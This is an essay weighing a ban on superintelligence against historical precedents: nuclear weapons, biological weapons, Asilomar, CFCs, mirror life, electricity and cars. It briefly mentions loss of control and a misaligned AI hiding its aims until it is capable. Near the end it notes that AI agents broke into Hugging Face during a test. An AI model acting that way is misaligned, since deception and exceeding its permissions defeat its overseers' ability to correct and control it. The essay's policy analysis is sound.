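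Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (reprinted in Watts Up With That?'s *Infinite Friction*, 2026), rejects the idea that such a balance would bring stability. He describes nuclear stability as a "static balance of power" and argues that with AI, stability can come only from control "of the continuum". The contrast has some merit, because a warhead from 1970 can still destroy a city, so a country with enough of them can stop building and remain safe. An AI model from two years ago may be useless against the newest one, and no country could be sure that its models were good enough to keep it safe.

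But this objection does not apply equally to every policy borrowed from the nuclear case. If AI allows no stable balance, a race is more dangerous, and governments have more reason to agree to stop it. The agreement would also be harder to keep, however, because even a small violation could greatly benefit the violator.

The threat of sabotage also depends on rivals noticing in time. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the first atomic explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, "a world-changing moment". When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from it within days. The first superintelligence might leave no such trace, and even its makers might not recognise it at first.

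Nuclear history moderately supports the claim that hostile governments can agree on limits and that inspectors can count physical objects. It gives much less support to the claim that every government would accept a complete ban. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were both vulnerable and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean. If supporters of a ban are right, every country is already vulnerable to superintelligence, but the governments concerned would have to believe this before it could lead them to an agreement.

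### The advantage of being first

American officials often cite the atomic bomb to argue for developing AI quickly. Gibbons quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post from the Department of Energy: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." Gibbons believes the Manhattan Project comparison is one of the ways nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and wants the government to have time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

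A serious version of the argument for racing draws on a scenario in a commentary from LawAI, a research institute. In it, a country with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, could set the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to work on breaking its enemies' computer defences. That country might win any war, and might be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up. The commentary raises the question of whether the rivals' nuclear arsenals would still hold it back.

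Nuclear weapons would probably still deter attacks for some time, even as AI advances. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of a first strike that destroys 95% of an enemy's weapons. If the enemy had 600 warheads, roughly the size of China's stockpile in 2025, 30 would survive, enough to destroy the largest American cities. Few leaders would attack at that risk, and AI cannot make them certain that no warheads would survive.

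The American nuclear monopoly did not provide a decisive advantage either. In the four years it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the Communists were winning the civil war in China. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and ethical and political constraints discouraged it from using them to dominate the world. Being first helped the United States, but much less than the slogan implies.

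A superintelligence could give its owner a larger advantage than the bomb did because, unlike a bomb, it might improve itself and actively prevent rivals from catching up. This difference strengthens the argument for racing only if the winner can control what it has built. If the argument from loss of control is right, the first country to succeed would gain only a brief lead before a disaster that harmed every country, including itself. How a race affects the chance of that disaster depends on how close the rivals are and how they respond to one another, so the effect cannot be determined from the history of the nuclear race alone.

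### Why the physicists built it anyway

Some people who are developing superintelligence think it might destroy civilisation. To explain why they build it anyway, Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, turns to Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, because many of the physicists who built the bomb were also frightened by it. Tallarita finds that the physicists' reasons sound very much like those of AI developers today, and concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, it is extremely likely that somebody will build it.

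One reason was a belief that nobody could prevent it. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, said that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them. James Chadwick, later the head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would inevitably make a bomb. He started taking sleeping pills, and said 28 years later that he had taken them every night since.

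Oppenheimer's remark is more convincing about knowledge than about weapons. Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission with equipment that fitted on a table, and others would have found it soon afterwards. Building a bomb took enormous factories and a government willing to pay for them during a war. If superintelligence needs giant data centres, it is more like the bomb than the discovery of fission, because somebody has to decide to pay for it.

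A related reason was the fear that the enemy would build the bomb first. Frisch and Peierls thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because the fallout would probably kill large numbers of civilians. But they also thought that Germany might be developing one, that no shelter would be effective against it, and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) describes similar reasoning in the letter that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and compares the atomic scientists with AI scientists.

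Germany turned out not to be a serious competitor in the race for the atomic bomb. By 1942 the German army had given up on building one for use in that war, though the Allies did not know it. Scientific American notes that the German effort stopped in 1944. Work in America continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience when it became clear that there would be no German bomb. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1940, and nobody could have known then that it was mistaken, so Common Dreams goes too far in concluding from this history that seeking safety by outpacing rivals is an illusion. The more useful lesson is that a project begun for fear of a rival may continue after the rival drops out, unless someone decides in advance what would justify stopping.

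The argument for a counter-threat also depended on the bomb's owners being able to control it. A British bomb could deter Germany from using its own, but an uncontrolled British superintelligence could not deter an uncontrolled German one. Developers who say they must build superintelligence before somebody worse does are assuming that they can control theirs, or at least that they have a better chance of doing so. If they are wrong, the most famous reason for building the bomb does not support building superintelligence.

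Tallarita's other reasons concern status and disbelief. Nuclear weapons became a mark of national power, and the Australian diplomat Richard Butler found over a long career that nuclear states never persuaded others that only their own security justified having the bomb. A ban on superintelligence that applied equally to all would avoid this complaint. As for disbelief, the chemist Frederick Soddy said in a 1904 lecture that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the Earth, but he did not expect it to happen. Tallarita has worried about superintelligence since 2015 but admits that the idea has not meaningfully affected his own choices.

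Some physicists tried to slow the development of the bomb. Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret, and Grace, in a study included in Hatz's review, judges that he had limited or ambiguous success. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Spies later passed many of the project's remaining secrets to the Soviets. Citing this espionage, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that rival AI teams would probably stay close behind the leader, so a company cannot count on a long, quiet period at the end of development to make its system safe.

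These failures are evidence that scientists working alone, or in secret, are unlikely to hold back a technology that governments want. They are weaker evidence against a ban that governments enforce, since no government tried to stop the bomb before it existed. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the opposite lesson to Tallarita's, arguing that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a moral and political responsibility. Many of the bomb's builders came to agree. Some of them founded the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, according to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

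Even if somebody was bound to build the bomb, people still influenced when it arrived and who had it. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* estimates that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later, and probably in several countries at about the same time. The essay argues from this against pausing AI, because a delay might only narrow the gap between competitors. A supporter of a conditional ban would value the extra years for safety research, but would need an agreement that also restrained other countries.

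## Technologies that were banned or held back

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) argues from examples of restraint other than nuclear weapons that "'inevitable' is a choice, not a physical law". People who think a ban is hopeless often argue that nobody can stop a technology that somebody else wants to build. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports them, but it is only one case.

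One example of people stopping a dangerous technology would refute the claim that they never can, but it would not show that they could stop superintelligence, because it is much easier to give up something useless or easily replaced than something valuable. The details of each case therefore matter, especially what people gave up and how compliance was checked.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, make, acquire or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. It has 189 members but no independent inspectors (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). In December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told members that the convention gives them no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). A country that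 suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

The Soviet Union, which had a veto, helped to draft the treaty but violated it from the start. It ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that plausible. Outsiders learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989.

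Even so, no country now admits to having such weapons, and Guterres credits the treaty with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years. It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty achieved, because germs are awkward weapons that act slowly and may infect the attacker's own troops. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed and without asking for anything in return, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons. Most governments gave up weapons they hardly wanted, while the Soviet Union still wanted them and kept making them. A government that believed it could control a superintelligence would probably want one far more than Soviet generals wanted anthrax, so a ban that relied on signatures alone would be even less secure.

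Adding inspections later has proved very difficult, partly because a tank that brews vaccine can also brew anthrax. Negotiators worked for six years on a system of visits, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that visits would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets. A working group has since taken up the subject again. In August 2026, CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026) reported that the group's members had agreed on some text but had little time left.

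### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments the group found most worrying, such as giving bacteria new toxins or inserting DNA from animal viruses. No law or inspector enforced the request, but scientists seem to have complied.

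The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that the research should continue under stringent guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). A few experiments stayed off limits, and the rest required containment that increased with their risk, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room and bacteria bred to die outside it. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work, turned this scheme into rules in 1976 and could withhold grants from universities that ignored them. It relaxed the rules over the next few years because the experiments revealed no unusual danger. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by altered bacteria.

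Asilomar is a precedent for a pause followed by licensing, but gives little support to a ban. The biologists could learn about the danger in small steps, by experimenting on weakened bacteria in sealed rooms with little risk to the public. People who expect AI to progress gradually hope to learn about its dangers in the same way, though MIRI doubts that this would work for a system strong enough to escape. The biologists also had less money at stake, because most worked at universities and hardly anyone had yet invested in gene splicing.

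### Human cloning and gene editing

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of governments outlawed the cloning of human babies. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding, and the United States has no federal ban. Nobody has shown credible evidence of a cloned child. Laws and public revulsion are probably part of the reason, but so is a lack of demand. When Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2017, they put 79 embryos into surrogate mothers to obtain two healthy infants. Few prospective parents would accept those odds when they could use ordinary fertility treatment.

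Editing the genes of an embryo might prevent inherited disease, but the changes pass to later generations. In October 2015 a UNESCO panel called for a moratorium on the practice until the public had debated it more widely (UN News, 2015). Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

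The world learned of He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment because journalists found his entry in a clinical trials register and because he wanted the credit, not because an inspector caught him. A World Health Organization committee then recommended an international register, which funders and scientific journals could help enforce by rejecting unregistered work. According to Axios' *World Health Organization calls for strong gene editing framework* (2019), scientists were still divided over a complete moratorium.

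The norm against editing embryos survived this breach, partly because the harm did not spread beyond a few children. A ban on superintelligence would have less room for failure, since a single breach might cause a catastrophe.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs, and they later agreed to end it almost entirely. Every country has joined. Members report what they make and trade, restrict trade with outsiders, and contribute to a fund that helps poorer countries switch. Nearly all production has stopped, and the ozone layer is recovering.

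Scientists can also check compliance with the treaty by measuring CFCs in the air, and no government can falsify those measurements. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can take some encouragement from the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. However, governments already had a theory of ozone depletion that chemists could test in a laboratory, and there is still no such theory for superintelligence.

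It also helped that the largest manufacturers could make substitutes and that a worldwide rule meant their competitors had to switch too. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a June 2026 debate in which somebody asked how the rest of the world could hold a dozen technologically advanced states to limits on dangerous biology. Two speakers pointed to the Montreal Protocol and argued that countries had complied because the benefits were broad, and only partly because of formal accountability. The equivalent substitute for superintelligence would be specialised AI that provided most of the medical and economic benefits without the danger.

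### Restraint without a treaty

Katja Grace and Jeffrey Heninger, of the research group AI Impacts, have collected cases of "resisted technological temptations", in which people did not develop a technology, or greatly slowed its development, despite real incentives to pursue it. Many of these cases involved no international agreement.

Nuclear power in the United States is the best-known example of a technology being held back. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors they had ordered. Regulators approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012, and the first of those approved in 2012 did not enter service until 2023. No law forbade reactors, but stricter safety rules made them slower and more expensive to build, and protests, high interest rates and weak growth in demand for electricity discouraged utilities further.

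Public opposition alone has held back research on geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over Sweden in 2021 to test equipment, but called it off after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. They abandoned the project in 2024. This restraint may be weakening, since a British government agency announced in 2025 that it would fund small outdoor experiments.

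Medical ethics has also held back human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such a trial can test a vaccine on perhaps a hundred people within weeks, whereas in a standard trial researchers enrol many thousands and wait for some of them to catch the disease. Ethics committees allow challenge trials for certain treatable diseases, such as malaria. No country used one to test the first Covid vaccines, although tens of thousands of people offered to take part.

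Heninger infers that regulation in a leading country can stop progress in a whole industry. Most innovation happens in a few places that combine skills, money and stable law, and he thinks that when regulation destroys such a cluster, innovation usually ends instead of moving abroad. He also thinks it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop others from copying it. Nuclear power only partly fits this account. France built most of its reactors while new orders in America were dwindling, and China is now building more than any other country. Both started with existing designs, which is consistent with Heninger's point about copying, but neither stopped because America did. Most of his examples also cover only about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about a permanent ban.

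### The harm that restraint can do

Critics of regulation use nuclear power as a warning. Burning coal releases fine particles that damage the heart and lungs, while reactors release almost none. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. In 2017 Peter Lang estimated that it could have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths worldwide if reactors had kept getting cheaper and spreading as quickly as they had in the early years.

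A rough calculation for America gives a smaller but still very large number. A big reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. By one widely used European estimate, coal power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, so a reactor that replaces coal saves about 200 lives a year. If 100 of the cancelled reactors had each replaced coal for 40 years, they would have saved about 800,000 lives. The real number would be lower, because some would have replaced gas, which is much cleaner than coal, or produced electricity nobody needed. Lang's total is also uncertain, since it assumes costs would have kept falling for decades, and regulation was only one reason they didn't.

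This history fits Sunstein's warning about precaution, since people paid more attention to the deaths reactors might cause than to those coal was already causing. But no reactor accident could kill everyone. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than eight times Lang's highest figure. The history of nuclear power is therefore a good reason to estimate carefully the benefits lost by a ban on superintelligence, but those losses could still be smaller than the risk.

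### What the lists leave out

Lists of restrained technologies are unreliable because people remember the inventions that changed the world and forget those that people gave up or never pursued. Anyone who reasons only from famous inventions will conclude that technologies are never stopped. Between 1961 and 1973, for example, the United States tested nuclear explosives for excavating harbours and releasing natural gas, but few people now think of this as a technology that humanity gave up.

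Using nuclear explosions to extract natural gas is also not a clear case of restraint. The explosions left the gas radioactive, so customers did not want it, and the project looked unlikely to be profitable. A list that includes such failures exaggerates how often people refuse something valuable. Grace herself acknowledges that biological weapons may not be useful.

A fair count would also include bans that failed. In 1899, four years before the first aeroplane flew, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. Germany and France were among those that declined to renew the ban in 1907, and in 1911 an Italian airman dropped bombs in Libya. Governments had readily agreed to the ban when aerial bombing was barely possible, but abandoned it as bombing began to look useful.

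### Mirror life

The current campaign against mirror life is the closest case to a ban on superintelligence, because nobody has created mirror life and some experts think it could cause a global catastrophe. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

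In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, one whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Some of them had long hoped to make one. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues explain that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so would probably miss many signs of a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It could still find food, since some nutrients are identical to their mirror images and common bacteria can live on those alone. It might therefore spread through the environment and fatally infect people, animals and crops. Most of the scientists were initially sceptical of the danger, and they acknowledge that their analysis is uncertain.

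Some scientists recommend banning research that aims to create mirror bacteria, along with certain steps towards it, such as making a complete mirror genome. They would still let researchers make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The ban would stay in place unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, which gives it the same form as the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It would also cover bacteria engineered to die outside a laboratory, because once somebody had made one, others could remove the safeguard fairly easily.

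Some scientists think the danger of mirror life is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist quoted in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus, 2026), points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He also expects several common antibiotics to work. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would be effective, but the evidence on immunity is less certain. Researchers could settle part of this dispute by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything that can reproduce.

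GESDA also notes that much of the recent alarm about mirror life is linked to philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk and the far future. Some of the same networks support work on the dangers of AI, so the two campaigns are not fully independent examples of scientists calling for a ban.

Ireland reported that by February 2026 there was still no moratorium on creating mirror life, although several American funders had refused to support research aimed at creating it and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, has called for governments to define "red lines", perhaps through a dedicated global forum. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirmed that mirror life did not yet exist and might be possible in 10 to 30 years. The same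 month, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect it, but detecting a mirror bacterium in the wild would come too late to prevent its creation.

Scientists also disagree about where a prohibition should begin. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could help manufacture drugs, but it would be an important step towards a living mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". The same reasoning favours restricting AI well below superintelligence, although that would forbid more of what people want.

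Mirror life gives modest support to the claim that a ban is justified, because it shows that leading scientists, including some who wanted to build mirror organisms, can think it reasonable to prohibit an invention based on a forecast. It gives almost no support to the claim that a ban is feasible. Nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by 2026 even without the campaign, so the absence of one does not show that pledges work. Some of the 2024 scientists warned in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough and that governments need to adopt lasting policies.

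The pledges are also easy to make. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, think mirror life will be easier to prevent than nuclear weapons were to control, because nobody has built it and it appears to offer little benefit. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise the United States to commit to not developing it even if it suspects others of doing so. Renouncing superintelligence unilaterally would be much harder to defend. In the discussion of Sharpe's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a slowdown by the United States alone would narrow its lead over rivals, leaving less time for safety work when it mattered most.

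### Superintelligence beside the other cases

The table compares these technologies on features that seem to have made restraint easier or harder. The ratings are rough judgements of how each technology looked when people were deciding whether to restrain it.

| Technology | Military value | Commercial value | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Breadth of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | None | Other weapons | Hard | Narrow |
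| Recombinant DNA | Some | Uncertain, later large | Few | Hard | Broad |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Little | Small | Fertility treatment, embryo screening | Hard before a birth | Narrow |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Little | Large | Good | Easy, from the air | Moderate |
| American nuclear power | Indirect | Large | Coal and gas | Easy | Mostly electricity |
| Mirror life | Doubtful | Small | Chemical synthesis | Hard | Narrow |
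| Superintelligence, if controllable | Possibly decisive | Possibly enormous | Partial, from weaker AI | Large data centres easy, research hard | Almost unlimited |

People in these cases never gave up something of great value without having a good substitute. CFCs and nuclear power were valuable, but manufacturers could switch to other chemicals and utilities could burn coal. Recombinant DNA had the fewest substitutes, and scientists put off the riskiest experiments for only seven months. A lasting ban on a controllable superintelligence would therefore be harder to maintain than any of these restraints.

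A superintelligence that nobody could control would have little of this value, so it would be much more like mirror life. But governments and companies that believed they could control it would still have strong reasons to build it. Kalra and colleagues warn that even mirror life might attract someone who thought it could be used as a controllable weapon.

Large data centres are easier to find than a fermenter full of anthrax, and weaker AI might make a ban on superintelligence more acceptable, as substitutes did for the ban on CFCs. But substitutes would be harder to find for superintelligence, because it might be useful for almost everything and nobody could list all its uses. CFCs had few enough important uses that chemists could look for a replacement for each one.

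## The comparison with electricity, jet engines and farming

Opponents of a ban have their own precedents, which are technologies that did great harm but that society was right to keep. Electricity killed people, aircraft crashed, and farming destroyed older ways of life, yet few people now wish these technologies had been banned. The comparisons count against a ban only if superintelligence shares the features that made the older technologies worth keeping, mainly that their benefits were large and that people could recover from their harms. Opponents can make a good case that superintelligence would bring large benefits, but according to the argument from loss of control, people could not recover from the harm it might do.

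### Pausing electricity in 1880

Supporters of a pause often say they favour technology and growth, with AI as the only exception. One essay against pausing argues that this position will become less credible as AI accounts for more of that growth. It compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but stopping it would have blocked progress on most of the others.

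The supply of workers limits growth. A company can buy more machines, but if it can't find more workers to run them, each extra machine adds less than the last. AI that could do everything workers do would remove this limit, because companies could build the workers too. Suppose a set of data centres, robots and factories could earn enough in two and a half years to pay for a second set. The economy would then double every two and a half years, which is growth of about 32% a year. At 3%, roughly the world's present rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Simple growth models therefore predict that AI able to replace human labour would make growth ten times faster or more. AI would then be the source of nearly all improvement in living standards, and stopping it would be much like stopping technological progress.

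However, a ban on superintelligence would leave other AI in use. One reader of the essay expected growth to rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, because companies would keep adapting it to robots and other uses. The essay's author was more doubtful about robots, and pointed out that the best-known pause proposals would restrict the supply of chips, which developers also need to train robots.

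Even if the reader is right, anyone who trusts the growth models should think a ban very expensive and weigh that cost against the risk. Ten years of 5% growth makes an economy 1.6 times as large, while ten years of 30% growth makes it almost 14 times as large.

The history of electricity includes a closer parallel to a ban on superintelligence. In 1888, after several accidental deaths in New York, the engineer Harold Brown proposed limiting alternating current to 300 volts. Electric lighting would have stayed legal, but power companies needed thousands of volts to send electricity cheaply over long distances, so the limit would have prevented much of what later made electricity so useful. A narrow ban can therefore prevent nearly as much benefit as a broad one if the most dangerous version of a technology is also the most valuable. Whether this is true of superintelligence depends on how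 many of the same benefits weaker AI can provide. The parallel is weaker on risk, because high voltage killed people a few at a time, and engineers could learn from each death how to insulate the wires.

### The worlds that farming ended

The second part of the essay argues that the threat from AI is not new in kind. Farming would have felt like an existential risk to hunter-gatherers 12,000 years ago, and in a sense they would have been right, since war, slavery and population replacement wiped out entire cultures. But the world went on without those cultures, and the author thinks it is likewise a mistake to treat the end of the human species as the end of the world. On this view, AI would add a new class of thinking beings, who would have most of the future's friendships, discoveries and joys. The author expects people to coexist peacefully with them, considers human extinction possible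 but unlikely, and would gladly give up the familiar world for material progress.

Archaeology supports the grim half of this comparison. Ancient DNA suggests that the farmers who reached Britain around 4000 BC almost entirely replaced the hunter-gatherers there. About 1,500 years later, newcomers from the continent replaced roughly 90% of the farmers' ancestry.

But these examples also show why people might resist. A hunter-gatherer who foresaw all this would have had an excellent reason to keep the farmers out, and would have taken little comfort in the prosperity of strangers thousands of years later. One reader objected that the people who took up farming expected it to feed themselves and their children. Another added that most hunter-gatherers never took up farming, and that growing populations of farmers displaced them.

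The author replied that most of humanity is not developing AI either, so in an important sense "we" are not making this trade. That is true, but it strengthens the complaint about consent, because it puts most people alive today in the position of the hunter-gatherers.

The favourable verdict on farming also comes from the descendants of the farmers who replaced other people. People living after a conquest will probably be glad it happened, so their approval is poor evidence that the people who were replaced should have allowed it.

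Farming never threatened everybody at once either. It took more than 5,000 years to spread from the Middle East to Britain, and a few peoples still live mainly by hunting and gathering. The essay concedes that human extinction is technically a new risk but argues that the boundary around our species is as arbitrary as the boundary around a tribe.

That reply rests on a moral view about artificial successors, and Barnett defends a version of it in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He thinks it is largely arbitrary, from an impartial standpoint, to privilege human values over those of AIs. He respects the autonomy of many people whose values he strongly rejects, and he would try to treat an advanced AI the same way.

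Many people reject this view, and not necessarily out of prejudice. Nobody knows whether AIs will have experiences, and if they have none, a world of machines would contain nobody to enjoy it. Even if they do, their happiness would not make killing humans less wrong, just as a murderer's later happiness does not excuse the murder. Barnett's principle is also mainly about how to treat AIs once they exist. Someone could agree that AIs would deserve rights and still think it reckless to create ones that might kill everybody.

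### Learning from crashes

In June 2026 Yann LeCun compared banning superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920. His point was that engineers learn to make a technology safe by building it. Nobody had built a working jet engine in 1920, so nobody could have written sensible safety rules for one.

The early history of jet airliners supports him. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner in service, and in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the cabin split. They concluded that the strain of repeated flights had cracked the metal near the corners of openings in the fuselage, and manufacturers designed later airliners accordingly.

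De Havilland had put a section of cabin through about 18,000 simulated flights before the metal failed, whereas the two lost aircraft had made only about 1,300 and 900. But its engineers had earlier put the same section under unusually high pressure, which had accidentally strengthened it. The test result was therefore misleading, and de Havilland found this out only when the aircraft crashed.

This is good evidence for LeCun's point that experience reveals faults that nobody finds by planning. It is also a warning about superintelligence, which might also pass its tests for a misleading reason. The engineers could correct their mistake because they and nearly everyone else survived it.

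Learning by trial and error works only if each error is small compared with everything at stake. Risks add up over repeated accidents just as they do over repeated releases. If engineers needed 20 serious accidents to make a technology safe, and each had a 5% chance of destroying civilisation, they would probably not survive long enough to make it safe.

LeCun expects gradual progress, so he can reply that the early failures, like those of 2026, will be small and will teach developers how to avoid larger ones. They may not teach the right lessons if, as MIRI fears, a misaligned AI would hide its aims at first. A ban on superintelligence alone would also let developers keep learning from weaker systems. LeCun's comparison is therefore a strong objection to stopping all AI research, but it counts against a ban on superintelligence only if the failures of superintelligence would be as limited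 as those of aircraft.

### A million road deaths a year

Jerry Kaplan prefers to compare AI with cars. In Persuasion he notes that road accidents kill more than a million people worldwide every year. In the United States they cost between $460 billion and $560 billion a year, or nearly $2 trillion including lost life and long-term disability. Governments respond with traffic lights, seat-belt laws and rules against drunk driving, but do not ban cars, because people value being able to drive to the grocery store. Kaplan adds that AI drivers could reduce the toll by 80 to 90%, and expects a movement to ban human drivers within a few decades.

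Self-driving cars do not require superintelligence, however. Kaplan also cites colleagues at Stanford who report that AI is transforming their research, but he attributes this to "merely the current early wave of AI systems". These benefits are a strong argument against banning AI in general, but they count against banning superintelligence only if a government could not ban it without banning other AI too.

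Kaplan's medical example is better. AI could help somebody design a deadly virus, but it could also help researchers develop a vaccine against that virus, or even a universal vaccine, and he asks whether fear of the virus should make us give up the vaccine. He also suggests replacing "destroy" with "save" in the claim that AI will destroy humanity, and noticing how much more plausible it sounds. This is a fair reminder that a ban might remove a protection. But AI could be capable of both saving and destroying humanity, and a vaccine would not help against an AI that nobody could control.

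Cars also pose a different kind of risk from superintelligence. Crashes are mostly separate events, so if a million people die on the roads this year, about a million will probably die next year. Insurers can therefore set premiums, and governments can find out within a few years whether a new law saves lives. Suppose instead that a technology had a 1 in 8,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths would also be a million a year. But there would be a nearly 99% chance that it killed nobody in the first hundred years, so regulators would probably have no deaths to learn from. Insurance would be useless because nobody would survive the disaster.

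Counting expected deaths does not favour Kaplan either, unless the risk is very small. A 10% chance of killing everyone equals about 800 years of road deaths in expectation. Kaplan would say that the chance is far below 10%, because computers have no goals of their own. His argument then depends on whether he is right about that, and the comparison with cars adds little to it.

### AI as normal technology

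American journalist Derek Thompson thinks these disagreements come down to whether AI is normal. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) traces the word to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They classed AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly, and which people could control without drastic measures.

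Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into the invention of methods, the development of products and the spread of those products through the economy, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

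The essay describes similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A widely sold tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as a clue, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. The program AlphaZero took only a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could not let them learn through crashes.

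If AI spreads this slowly, society has time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from failures. For example, after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock-market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

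The essay's argument depends on the assumption that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a company's own test. They caused limited harm, but hospitals' slowness to adopt AI would offer no protection if a much more capable system escaped from a laboratory.

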